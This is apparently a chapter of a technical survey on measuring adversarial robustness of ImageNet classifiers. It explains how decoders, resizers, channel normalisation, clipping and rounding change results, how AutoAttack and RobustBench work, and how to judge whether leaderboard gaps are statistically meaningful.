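The same photograph can produce different pixel values even before resizing. ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, which describe each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of wave patterns. A decoder turns these patterns back into pixels, and some decoders use faster, less exact arithmetic. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) found that TensorFlow used the fast method by default on some systems and the accurate one on others, while Pillow used the accurate one.

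*SysNoise* trained a ResNet-50 on images decoded with Pillow. It scored 76.43% when the test images were decoded with either Pillow or OpenCV, but 75.31% with FFmpeg, a program mainly for video. A network trained with FFmpeg scored 76.32% with FFmpeg and 75.73% with Pillow. As with resizing, the match between training and test mattered more than the quality of the decoder. Converting the colours to a video format and back lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.09 points, but lowered the smallest Swin network's by 1.21.

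A new version of the same software can also change the result. Croce and colleagues warn that the ImageNet figures on RobustBench, even for clean accuracy, may vary slightly with the versions of packages such as torchvision. This may be why they list the ordinary ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.52% in the L∞ table and 76.72% in the table for common corruptions, a difference they don't explain. It amounts to ten of the 5,000 photographs. For comparison, the two highest-ranked networks in the L∞ table are only six photographs apart in robust accuracy.

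One way to avoid all of these differences is to share the decoded and resized pixels instead of the procedure for producing them. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* did this with ImageNet-S, a version of the dataset for measuring decoder and resizer effects. It stores each picture as an array of numbers instead of a JPEG file.

### How these differences compare with an attack

Two resizers can produce pixel values that differ by about as much as an attacker is allowed to change them. Parmar and colleagues shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with several libraries and compared the results with Pillow's bicubic method. PyTorch's bilinear method had a signal-to-noise ratio of 37.66 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 3.3 of the 255 steps. The usual L∞ budget allows each pixel value to change by at most 4 steps. Because the differences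 between resizers concentrate at the edges of objects, some pixels must have changed by far more than that. However, the faces shrank by a factor of 3.4, more than the 500 by 375 photograph does.

A different resizer lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy by a percentage point or two, while an adversarial attack within the usual perturbation limit reduces it to zero. The resizer's changes to the image, like random noise, are not aimed at the network's weaknesses, so their effects mostly cancel out.

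Parmar and colleagues measured the effect of resizing with the Fréchet Inception Distance rather than accuracy. This score compares two sets of pictures through the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet, and is zero for identical sets. Real faces shrunk with PyTorch's bilinear method scored 4.36 against the same faces shrunk with Pillow's bicubic method. Faces generated by the StyleGAN2 network scored 2.98 against real ones when both were shrunk with Pillow's bicubic method. By this measure, the choice of resizer made a bigger difference than replacing every real face with a generated one.

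The evidence is mixed on whether training a network to resist attacks also helps it cope with small differences of this kind. SysNoise reports that a ResNet-50 and a RegNet trained against L∞ attacks often lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the decoder or resizer changed. But it also reports that this training reduced the standard deviation of a ResNet-50's scores from 1.07 to 0.42, though it lowered clean accuracy by 19.2 points. Resistance to changes of up to 4/255 does not guarantee resistance at edges where a new resizer changes a pixel by more than that.

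### When RobustBench cropped the pictures twice

A preprocessing error once changed the order at the top of a public leaderboard. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of validation photographs with common kinds of damage such as blur, snow and frost. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these kinds of damage are not chosen to fool a particular network. The downloaded images are already 224 by 224 pixels.

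RobustBench nevertheless put them through the usual procedure, enlarging each picture from 224 to 256 pixels and then cutting out the central 224 by 224. This kept only the middle 196 by 196 pixels of the original picture, or 76.6% of its area, and made every object 14% larger. If the picture had been cropped from a 500 by 375 photograph in the usual way, only 44% of that photograph was left. The enlargement also replaced the pixel values with weighted averages, which softens fine damage such as noise.

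Croce and colleagues corrected the procedure in May 2022 and announced that the correction had changed the ranking of the top two entries. They didn't name the networks in the announcement or give their scores before and after the correction.

The error may not have affected all networks equally. Larger objects can help a network trained with random resized crops, as Touvron and colleagues found, but the narrower view can also cut the object out of the image. Softer noise helps most where noise was the main problem. Small shifts are enough to change the ranking when scores are close, as they are for the networks in third and fourth place in a recent version of the table, which score 53.28% and 52.90%.

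The same mistake would be more serious with adversarial images. If someone saved them at 224 by 224 pixels and then ran the usual preprocessing, the enlargement would blur the carefully chosen changes and the crop would remove some of them. The attack would probably succeed less often, and the network would look more robust than it is.

### Do networks recognise the main object?

The centre crop rests on the assumption that the object to recognise is large and near the middle. Volkov and colleagues tested part of this assumption with the boxes that ReImageNet's annotators had drawn around objects. They cut out the contents of every box, which gave 96,051 small pictures with an average of 33% of the original area, and asked eight models to classify them. They then scored the answers in several ways:

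- **Largest** counts only the largest box in each photograph, as an approximation of the usual centre crop.
- **Any** counts a photograph as correct if the model recognises the object in at least one of its boxes.
- **All** counts every box separately.

The table shows four of the models. Gemma 4 is a language model that accepts images. The scores for the whole photograph come from this experiment and differ slightly from those in ReImageNet's main comparison.

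| Model | Whole photograph | Largest | Any | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.43% | 80.64% | 92.16% | 57.95% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.31% | 79.57% | 90.90% | 63.74% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 89.00% | 82.21% | 92.96% | 71.41% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.41% | 69.76% | 81.69% | 59.68% |

The "Any" score is 11 to 12 points higher than the "Largest" score for these four models, so in roughly one photograph in ten, a model recognises a smaller object but not the largest one. Volkov and colleagues conclude that this is a reason to question the standard preprocessing.

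The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. "Any" gives a model several chances on a photograph with several boxes, so some of the extra successes may be luck. The tight boxes also remove the surroundings, which the models evidently use. EVA-02 scored 10.8 points lower on the largest object alone than on the whole photograph. Volkov and colleagues also excluded overlapping boxes and widened each remaining box as far as possible without touching another. On these 38,628 wider crops, which covered 82% of the photograph on average, EVA-02 scored 77.81%, compared with 57.95% on all the tight crops.

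The experiment also never varied the centre crop, so it doesn't show how often the crop cuts off the labelled object. The published bounding boxes would make that easy to count.

There is better evidence that a model's prediction often doesn't match the largest object. On the 16,666 photographs with several valid classes, EfficientNetV2's prediction for the whole picture matched the label of the largest box 56.6% of the time. Where there was a second box, the prediction matched the label of the second largest 31.3% of the time.

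## What does channel normalisation do, and on which scale is an attack measured?

After the crop and the division by 255, most software normalises each value $x$ by subtracting a fixed mean for its colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}.$$

Channel normalisation rescales the pixel values, so a budget of 4/255 allows a much smaller change to the image if it is applied after normalisation than before. An attack that applies a budget meant for the original pixel scale to normalised values can be more than four times too weak.

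### The constants and what they do to a picture

The documentation page PyTorch's *torchvision.models* gives the constants for the library's ready-trained ImageNet networks. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | 0 becomes | 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 | 2.43 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 | 2.64 |

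A red value of 200 out of 255, for example, is 0.784 after the division and 1.31 after normalisation. The constants are the same for every image, so a dark image stays darker than a bright one, and anyone can recover the original values by multiplying by the standard deviation and adding the mean.

Inputs centred on zero make training easier. A unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the values in a small patch of the image, and training changes each weight in proportion to the value it multiplies. If all the values are positive, a single patch pushes all of the unit's weights up or all of them down, so training has to zigzag when some weights need to rise and others to fall. With values on both sides of zero, a single patch can raise some weights and lower others.

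A trained network works properly only when its input is normalised with the same constants as in training. Without normalisation, it receives red values from 0 to 1 instead of −2.12 to 2.25. This is equivalent to normalising a faded picture whose red values all lie between 124 and 182 out of 255.

### Where the constants come from

PyTorch's developers computed the normalisation constants on a random subset of the training set, but they no longer know which images they used, how many, or how they prepared them. In *Document origin of preprocessing mean / std*, the developer pmeier (2020) tried to reconstruct the calculation. Resizing each picture to 256 pixels and cropping it to 224 gave similar numbers for samples of 1,000 to 20,000 images. On the complete training set, the means were 0.484, 0.454 and 0.403, and the standard deviations were 0.225, 0.220 and 0.220.

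An earlier attempt by pmeier gave clearly different standard deviations because it averaged the variances of the pictures and then took the square root, whereas the original calculation probably averaged the standard deviations directly. For two pictures with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the first method gives 0.224 and the second gives 0.2. The second method also ignores differences in average brightness between pictures, so normalised ImageNet values have an overall standard deviation somewhat above 1.

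Even with this method, all ten published runs gave standard deviations slightly below the official ones. A very small original sample could explain this, or a resizer that smooths less and leaves more contrast. The gap has little practical effect, since the recomputed constants would raise the highest red value only from 2.25 to 2.29.

### Other networks use other scales

Keras, another neural-network library, supports three conventions. One is PyTorch's. Another divides the original values by 127.5 and subtracts 1, which is the same as using 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation on the 0-to-1 scale. The third puts the channels in the order blue, green, red and subtracts 103.939, 116.779 and 123.68 from them, without dividing. If the software doesn't reorder the channels, a network trained this way will receive a red strawberry as a blue one.

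CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, has its own normalisation constants, listed on the documentation page *preprocess cfg*. Rounded to three decimal places, the means are 0.481, 0.458 and 0.408, and the standard deviations are 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276.

The table compares the four conventions for the red channel. A grey level is one of the 255 steps on the original scale, so the usual budget of 4/255 allows a change of up to four grey levels.

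| Convention | Range of red values | Four grey levels on this scale | Grey levels if 4/255 is used on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | −2.12 to 2.25 | 0.068 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | −1.79 to 1.93 | 0.058 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 for every constant | −1 to 1 | 0.031 | 2 |
| Mean subtraction only | −123.68 to 131.32 | 4 | 0.016 |

A PyTorch forum user reported in *Imagenet Standard Normalization/Standardization* that Keras's EfficientNet used the standard deviations 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 as variances. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so software that receives a variance divides by its square root. It would therefore divide the red channel by √0.229, or about 0.479, instead of 0.229. The red values would then run from about −1.0 to 1.1, less than half the intended range.

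The report was right about earlier versions. Keras now also multiplies the result by 1/√0.229, or 2.09, which is needed to match the original EfficientNet, according to a comment in the code. This correction prevented some users from saving their models, and Choi (2023) fixed that problem in *Fix serialization error due to EagerTensor constant*.

Keras's EfficientNet takes images on the 0-to-255 scale and normalises them internally. An attack with the usual budget of 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale therefore needs ε = 4. Setting ε = 4/255 would make the perturbation limit 255 times too small.

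### Converting a perturbation budget

When an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to a picture, the mean cancels out:

$$\frac{(x+\delta)-\text{mean}}{\text{std}} - \frac{x-\text{mean}}{\text{std}} = \frac{\delta}{\text{std}}.$$

The conversion depends only on the standard deviation. A budget of 4/255 is 0.0157 on the 0-to-1 scale, and dividing by PyTorch's standard deviations gives 0.0685 for red, 0.0700 for green and 0.0697 for blue. If the attacker mistakenly applies 0.0157 after normalisation, red can change by at most 0.0157 × 0.229 = 0.0036 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.92 of a grey level, so the budget is 4.4 times too small.

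The opposite mistake is to give the converted budget of 0.0685 to an attack that works on the 0-to-1 scale. The attacker can then change each value by up to 17.5 grey levels, and a robust network will look much less robust than it is.

An L2 budget cannot be converted exactly to a single budget on the normalised scale, because the three channels have different standard deviations. A change with an L2 norm of 2.0 has a norm of 8.73 after normalisation if it is entirely in the red channel, and 8.93 if it is entirely in the green channel.

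Robust accuracy falls as ε grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls this relationship the robustness–perturbation curve and points out that a standard evaluation measures a single point on it. If the attack applies ε on the wrong scale, the evaluation measures a different point from the one intended.

PyTorch's tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) gives figures for such a curve. Inkawhich uses Goodfellow and colleagues' method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, to attack a network that recognises the handwritten digits of MNIST.

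| ε on the 0-to-1 scale | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.73% | 96.30% | 90.59% | 77.93% | 55.79% | 32.54% | 16.54% |

The standard deviation for MNIST is 0.3081. If someone applied ε = 0.3 after normalisation, the change on the original pixel scale would be only 0.092, and the network would score about 91% instead of 16.54%.

On ImageNet-1K, the mistake is easier to miss with an ordinary network. Its accuracy may be close to zero even when the attack is four times too weak, so the result looks normal. A robust network's accuracy would rise, but a reader could not detect the error from that number alone.

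Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known picture, a panda that GoogLeNet mistook for a gibbon, shows how ε can be ambiguous. The caption gives ε = 0.007, which the paper equates with the smallest step of an 8-bit image. On the 0-to-1 scale, however, 0.007 would be 1.8 grey levels. It roughly matches one step if GoogLeNet's inputs ran from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 0.0078.

### Putting normalisation inside the model

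The simplest way to avoid these mistakes is to make normalisation the model's first layer. If $f$ is the network that takes normalised values, the attacker works with

$$F(x) = f\left(\frac{x-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right),$$

which takes a picture on the 0-to-1 scale. The budget stays at 4/255 and the valid range at 0 to 1 for all three channels. The software computes the gradient through the extra layer automatically.

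*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses this method for a different kind of test. It classifies many copies of a picture with random noise and uses the results to calculate an L2 radius. With high probability, no change within that radius can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction. The noise is added before the normalisation layer, so the radius is on the original pixel scale. If the noise were added after that layer, every radius would be on the normalised scale and would look about 4.4 times larger.

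Croce and colleagues' code for attacking RobustBench's models with Foolbox, a library of attacks, sets the valid range to `bounds=(0, 1)`. AutoAttack prints the largest change it made and the highest and lowest values in the attacked pictures. For a CIFAR-10 test with a budget of 8/255, these were 0.03137, 1.00000 and 0.00000, as expected. Pictures that were already normalised would probably produce values outside the 0 to 1 range or far too large a change. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Advanced)*, a tutorial for another attack library, combines a ResNet-18 with a separate normaliser object, so that the attack can also start from ordinary pixel values.

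A wrapped model normalises its own input, so anyone using one has to leave that step out of their preprocessing. Normalising twice stretches the red values to a range of −11.4 to 7.7. This usually lowers clean accuracy sharply, so running the model on unattacked images first will usually expose the mistake.

An attacker can also change the normalised values directly and convert the budget to match. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, does this when a model takes standardised inputs, but still states its budgets on the 0-to-1 scale. On ImageNet-1K, the attacker would need a separate budget, step size and valid range for each channel. Forgetting to convert the budget or the step size weakens the attack. If the attacker converts the budget but leaves the step size at 1/255, each step changes a red value by only 0.23 grey levels. Ten steps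 from the original picture can then change that value by at most 2.3 of the four levels allowed.

Inkawhich's tutorial uses a third method. Its code computes the gradient with respect to the normalised image, converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale, adds the perturbation, clips the result and normalises it again. The gradients on the two scales differ only by a positive factor for each channel, so their signs match and the one-step L∞ attack is the same on either scale. An L2 attack would have to include the factor, because it uses the gradient's size as well as its sign.

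### Clipping to the valid range

Pixel values cannot exceed 255. If an attack adds 4 to a value of 253, the software clips the result to 255, and the actual change is 2. Most images contain many values that can change by the full 4, so the L∞ norm of the whole change usually remains 4/255. The L2 and L1 norms shrink because they depend on the changes to all the values.

Two attacks with the same nominal L2 budget may make changes of different sizes after clipping, especially on images with large black or white areas. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore measures the size of each change after clipping and reports the average over 1,000 images, in all three norms, next to the nominal budget.

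*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) offers a way to use the full budget. It was written with random noise in mind, a weak attack that becomes weaker still when clipping removes part of the noise. For a noise pattern $\delta$, the method finds the factor $\eta$ for which

$$\|\mathrm{clip}(x + \eta\delta) - x\|_2 = \varepsilon.$$

For example, an attack might change a picture with only two values, 254 and 100, by (3, −4), which has an L2 norm of 5. Clipping at 255 reduces the change to (1, −4), with a norm of 4.12. Multiplying the original change by 1.22 before clipping gives (1, −4.90), which has a norm of 5 again. The method computes this factor exactly, whereas a simpler program would have to try one factor after another.

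Clipping on the wrong scale does far more damage. If the software clips normalised values to between 0 and 1, every red value below 124 becomes 124 and every one above 182 becomes 182. The red value of a black pixel therefore rises by 124, which is 31 times the usual budget. The network may then misclassify many pictures because of the clipping, and look less robust than it is.

### Rounding to whole numbers

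Attacks produce fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Saving an adversarial image therefore changes each value by up to half a grey level, even in a format with lossless compression, such as PNG.

Rounding rarely matters with the usual L∞ budget of four levels. If the original pixel values are whole numbers, as they are after resizing with Pillow, rounding can't push a change over that limit. It can do so when the resizing software keeps fractional values. For example, adding 4 to 100.6 gives 104.6, which rounds to 105, a change of 4.4.

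Rounding matters much more for attacks that look for the smallest possible change. Suppose that an attack spreads a change evenly over all 150,528 values of a picture made of whole numbers. Any change with an L2 norm below

$$\frac{0.5}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.76$$

moves each value by less than half a grey level, and rounding removes it completely. Real attacks concentrate their changes to some extent, so part of the change survives.

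*Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding pixel values to whole numbers can undo attacks on ImageNet. Attacks that minimise the change tend to stop just past the border between two classes, so rounding sometimes moves the picture back to the correct side. Projected gradient descent with an L2 budget and Carlini and Wagner's attack both failed more often when pixel values had to be whole numbers. Rounding made almost no difference when the changes were large.

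Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after the pixel values were rounded to integers. When rounding made an attack fail, they searched for a nearby image that worked by changing one pixel value at a time, and they always found one. Many later evaluations pass the fractional values straight to the network, so some of the attacks they count as successful might fail once the images are saved to files.

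### Errors in published code

The clearest published case of a normalisation error is an earlier version of PyTorch's own tutorial. Inkawhich copied the network from a standard MNIST example that normalises its images, but left out that step. The network still scored 98.10% on unaltered digits, so the error wasn't obvious. Under attack at ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 8.69%, compared with 16.54% in the corrected version. The correction can't account for the whole difference, because the new version also uses a larger network.

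A thread on PyTorch's forum, *Pre-trained googlenet performance dropped when the input image was normalized*, describes a similar problem on ImageNet-1K. A user was training a generator of adversarial changes to fool GoogLeNet, and it succeeded far more often with pictures on the 0-to-1 scale than with normalised ones. According to PyTorch, all of its pretrained classifiers need the usual normalisation. GoogLeNet's internal step only converts the normalised input to a scale from −1 to 1, so the user was wrong to conclude that the network normalises its inputs itself. Without normalisation, the network receives faded pictures, and a change of a given size is 4.4 times larger relative to their contrast than it would be with normalised pictures. Either effect could raise the success rate without any improvement in the attack.

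An error in one line of evaluation code can also make a weak defence look robust. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Its developers had reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Correcting one line of the evaluation code raised the success rate to 100%. One warning sign was that Sabre had appeared more accurate under attack than on unaltered pictures. This sign would apply to scale errors too, though the paper doesn't present the bug as one. The developers changed the defence three more times, and each new version contained another bug that made it look robust.

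## Which images, budget and attacks do the standard robustness tests use?

The usual test of robustness on ImageNet-1K is the one used by RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run. It applies AutoAttack to a fixed set of 5,000 validation images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Many papers use other images, budgets or attacks, which can raise or lower the same network's score by several points.

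### RobustBench's rules

Croce and colleagues drew the 5,000 photographs at random because attacking all 50,000 would take too long. Even a small ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy of 25% took 1.6 hours on one graphics card, and larger or more robust networks take longer. They published the list so that others can test on the same photographs, and they also use it for common corruptions, the test whose preprocessing they later corrected. They took the budget of 4/255 from earlier researchers, who chose it because it was meant to leave the picture's true label unchanged.

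The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the input to a few levels. The gradient then gives the attacker no direction to move in.
- Classifiers with a random component, such as noise added to each picture. Their gradients vary from run to run, and so can their answers.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every picture before they answer, which makes the gradient very difficult or expensive to compute.

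According to Croce and colleagues, defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Testing them properly requires an adaptive attack designed for the particular defence, and nobody has found a standard attack that works reliably on all of them. Croce and colleagues concede that their rules could discourage research on such defences.

A new entry also needs a public paper and the network's weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. If someone else's attack makes the network misclassify more photographs than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard also lists the lower robust accuracy.

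Each network may keep its own resizing, cropping and input resolution. Croce and colleagues admit that the attacks are then not fully comparable, because the possible changes differ between networks. They accept this because they regard preprocessing as a design choice, like the network's architecture, which also strongly affects the result. They use 4/255 at every resolution because an L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, however many values there are. The attacker still has more values to change when a network takes larger inputs.

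### How AutoAttack's four attacks work

Users of ordinary projected gradient descent must choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice can make the network look more robust than it is. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, introduced AutoAttack, which is designed so that users have nothing to tune.

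**APGD-CE** is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. "CE" stands for cross-entropy, the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The step size starts at twice the budget, or eight grey levels on ImageNet-1K, so a value can cross its whole allowed range in one move. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

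The attack takes 100 steps and, by the paper's formula, checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. This lets the attack explore the allowed changes with large steps before refining the best result with smaller ones.

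**APGD-T** uses the same step rule with a different loss, because the gradient of cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. This happens when a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can cause it without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were almost entirely zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made the attack far more effective.

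Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the scores before the network converts them to probabilities. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a laptop scores 10 for "laptop", 8 for "notebook" and 4 for "desk". The loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or −0.33, and it stays −0.33 if every score is 1,000 times larger. It becomes positive once a wrong class takes the lead. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the score of one chosen class $t$ above that of the correct label:

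$$\text{targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}.$$

The attack runs 100 steps for each of nine target classes, which include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet-1K. AutoAttack's code picks the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. These are sensible targets, since most of the wrong answers in Ozbulak and colleagues' transfer experiments were already among the network's top five classes.

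**FAB-T** searches for the smallest change that reaches a target class, instead of the highest loss within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the two classes as flat, moves the image towards the nearest point on that boundary, and pulls it back towards the original. AutoAttack counts a success if the change fits within the budget. FAB-T also takes 100 steps for each of nine target classes.

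**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the network's scores move closer to a misclassification. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image. The set includes it because the other three attacks rely on gradients and can fail when a network's gradients are misleading.

AutoAttack runs the four in this order, and each one is applied only to the images that the previous ones failed to make the network misclassify. Croce and colleagues show a short run with two of the attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the network classified correctly before the attacks. APGD-CE succeeded on 19 of these, and APGD with the DLR loss succeeded on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 correctly classified, or 52%. An ordinary projected gradient descent attack had left accuracy at 58%.

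An image that withstands every attack goes through 1,900 gradient steps and up to 5,000 queries, so a robust network takes much longer to test than a weak one.

### How much stronger AutoAttack is

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

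The choice of loss affected robust accuracy more than the step-size rule did. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of projected gradient descent with cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Setting the step size automatically reduced this to 54.00%, and also switching to the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%.

Reznik and colleagues list the scores of 21 robust networks on ImageNet-1K under AutoAttack and under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, with the same images and budget. Here too, every network scored higher under projected gradient descent, by between 1.1 and 6.0 points. Robust accuracy measured with projected gradient descent alone therefore can't be compared with robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

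AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.40%. In the original run, Square Attack improved on the gradient attacks by more than 10 percentage points, a sign that the gradients were misleading. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever that improvement exceeds 0.2 points.

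Researchers still choose AutoAttack for the reasons its designers gave. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites AutoAttack's fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

### The ranking

In May 2026 Croce and colleagues' software package listed 30 ImageNet entries for the L∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows some of them.

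| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L (ARES) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | Swin-L (MeanSparse) | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L with Swin-L (MixedNUTS) | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L (ARES) | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 24 | WideResNet-50-2 (Salman and others) | 68.46% | 38.14% |
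| 25 | ResNet-50 (Salman and others) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| 30 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

MIMIR is a training method by Xu and colleagues, and ARES is a software library for robustness research. MeanSparse modifies an already trained network, in this case the one from ARES. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an accurate network with those of a robust one. A ConvStem replaces the first layer with several small convolutional layers.

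*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones, calls the third-placed network, the MeanSparse Swin-L, the top model, with a robust accuracy of 62.12%. The scores probably differ because Bunzel used the AutoAttack results, while the package lists the lowest robust accuracy from any attack. The package does this for at least one CIFAR-10 network, where AutoAttack left 66.58%, a further attack left 66.56%, and the package lists 66.56%. If the same explanation holds here, another attack lowered MeanSparse's score by 3.2 points, which would make the modified network slightly less robust than the ARES network it started from.

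### AdvXL, a stronger network outside the list

The highest score comes from a network that the package doesn't include. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.9% for their largest AdvXL network, compared with a robust accuracy of 59.7% for the network at the top of the list. They followed RobustBench's protocol, using AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on 5,000 validation photographs.

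The network is a ViT-g/14 vision transformer with 1,013 million parameters, about five times as many as Swin-L. Wang and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-1K and on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The DataComp-1B images have no ImageNet labels, so the network learned to match each image with its caption, which a CLIP-style text encoder converted into numbers.

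Adversarial training is expensive because the software has to attack each picture before the network can learn from it. Wang and colleagues saved computation by doing most of the training on tiny pictures with weak attacks:

| Stage | Pictures processed | Input resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Long, cheap training | 5.12 billion | 84 × 84 |
| Fine-tuning with a stronger attack | 38.4 million | 224 × 224 |
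| Final fine-tuning | 6.4 million | 336 × 336 |

An 84 by 84 image has 14% as many values as a 224 by 224 image. The whole run took about 12 times as much computation as the ARES Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

The improvement came from more data and longer training as well as model size. Under a simpler test with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, a ViT-H/14 trained only on ImageNet-1K scored 54.9%, barely above the 54.7% of a smaller ViT-L/16. Adding ImageNet-21K, a set of about 13 million photographs, and training for longer raised the ViT-H/14 to 60.5%. With DataComp-1B and still longer training, it reached 68.2%. More varied data helped even without longer training, raising the ViT-L/16 from 54.7% to 56.1% with the same total number of training photographs.

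Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only against L∞ attacks, but it also scored 70.4% against L2 attacks with a budget of 2 and 46.7% against L1 attacks with a budget of 75, the usual budgets for those norms on ImageNet-1K. The best earlier networks trained only against L∞ attacks had scored about 13 to 14 points lower.

### How far chance can move a score

Robust accuracy depends on the luck of the draw just as clean accuracy does, and the effect is larger with 5,000 photographs than with all 50,000. If the true robust accuracy is $p$ and the sample has $n$ photographs, the standard error is

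$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table uses MIMIR's 59.68% for $p$. About 95% of random samples would give a score within the range in the last column.

| Photographs | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.17 points | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.55 points | ±3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.69 points | ±1.4 points |
| 50,000 | 0.22 points | ±0.4 points |

Randomness in the attack matters much less. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 with four random seeds, the standard deviation of its robust accuracy was only 0.01 points. Software versions matter more, at least for clean accuracy, which changed by up to 0.16 points (eight images) between versions of PyTorch and torchvision. Croce and colleagues therefore fixed the versions, and they don't expect such differences to affect the overall ranking.

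The top two networks on the list are closer together than that. MIMIR's Swin-L leads the ARES Swin-L by six photographs, or 0.12 points.

The standard errors in the table can't tell us directly whether this gap is real. Both networks faced the same photographs, and many of these are easy for both or hard for both. A sample with more easy photographs would raise both scores and leave the gap about the same. The comparison therefore has to be paired, photograph by photograph. Let $b$ be the number of photographs that only the first network got right, and $c$ the number that only the second got right. The gap and its approximate standard error are

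$$\frac{b-c}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Nobody can compute these from the package's table, because it gives only totals. If the two networks had different results on 400 photographs, split 203 to 197, the gap would be 6 photographs and its standard error would be 20 photographs, or 0.4 points, more than three times the gap.

The gap would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the networks differed on exactly six photographs, all in MIMIR's favour. Equally good networks would produce a result that one-sided with probability $2 \times 0.5^6$, or 3.1%. If they differed on eight, with seven in MIMIR's favour, the probability would be 7.0%. Two networks trained by different methods are very unlikely to agree on all but six of 5,000 photographs, so the list doesn't establish which is more robust.

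Pairing can also show that a gap is real when an unpaired calculation leaves it in doubt. MIMIR's Swin-L leads the ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem by 99 photographs, or 1.98 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate samples gives a standard error of 0.98 points, so the gap is barely significant. If these two networks also differed on about 400 photographs, the paired standard error would be 0.4 points, and the gap would be about five standard errors.

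### The same networks on different photographs

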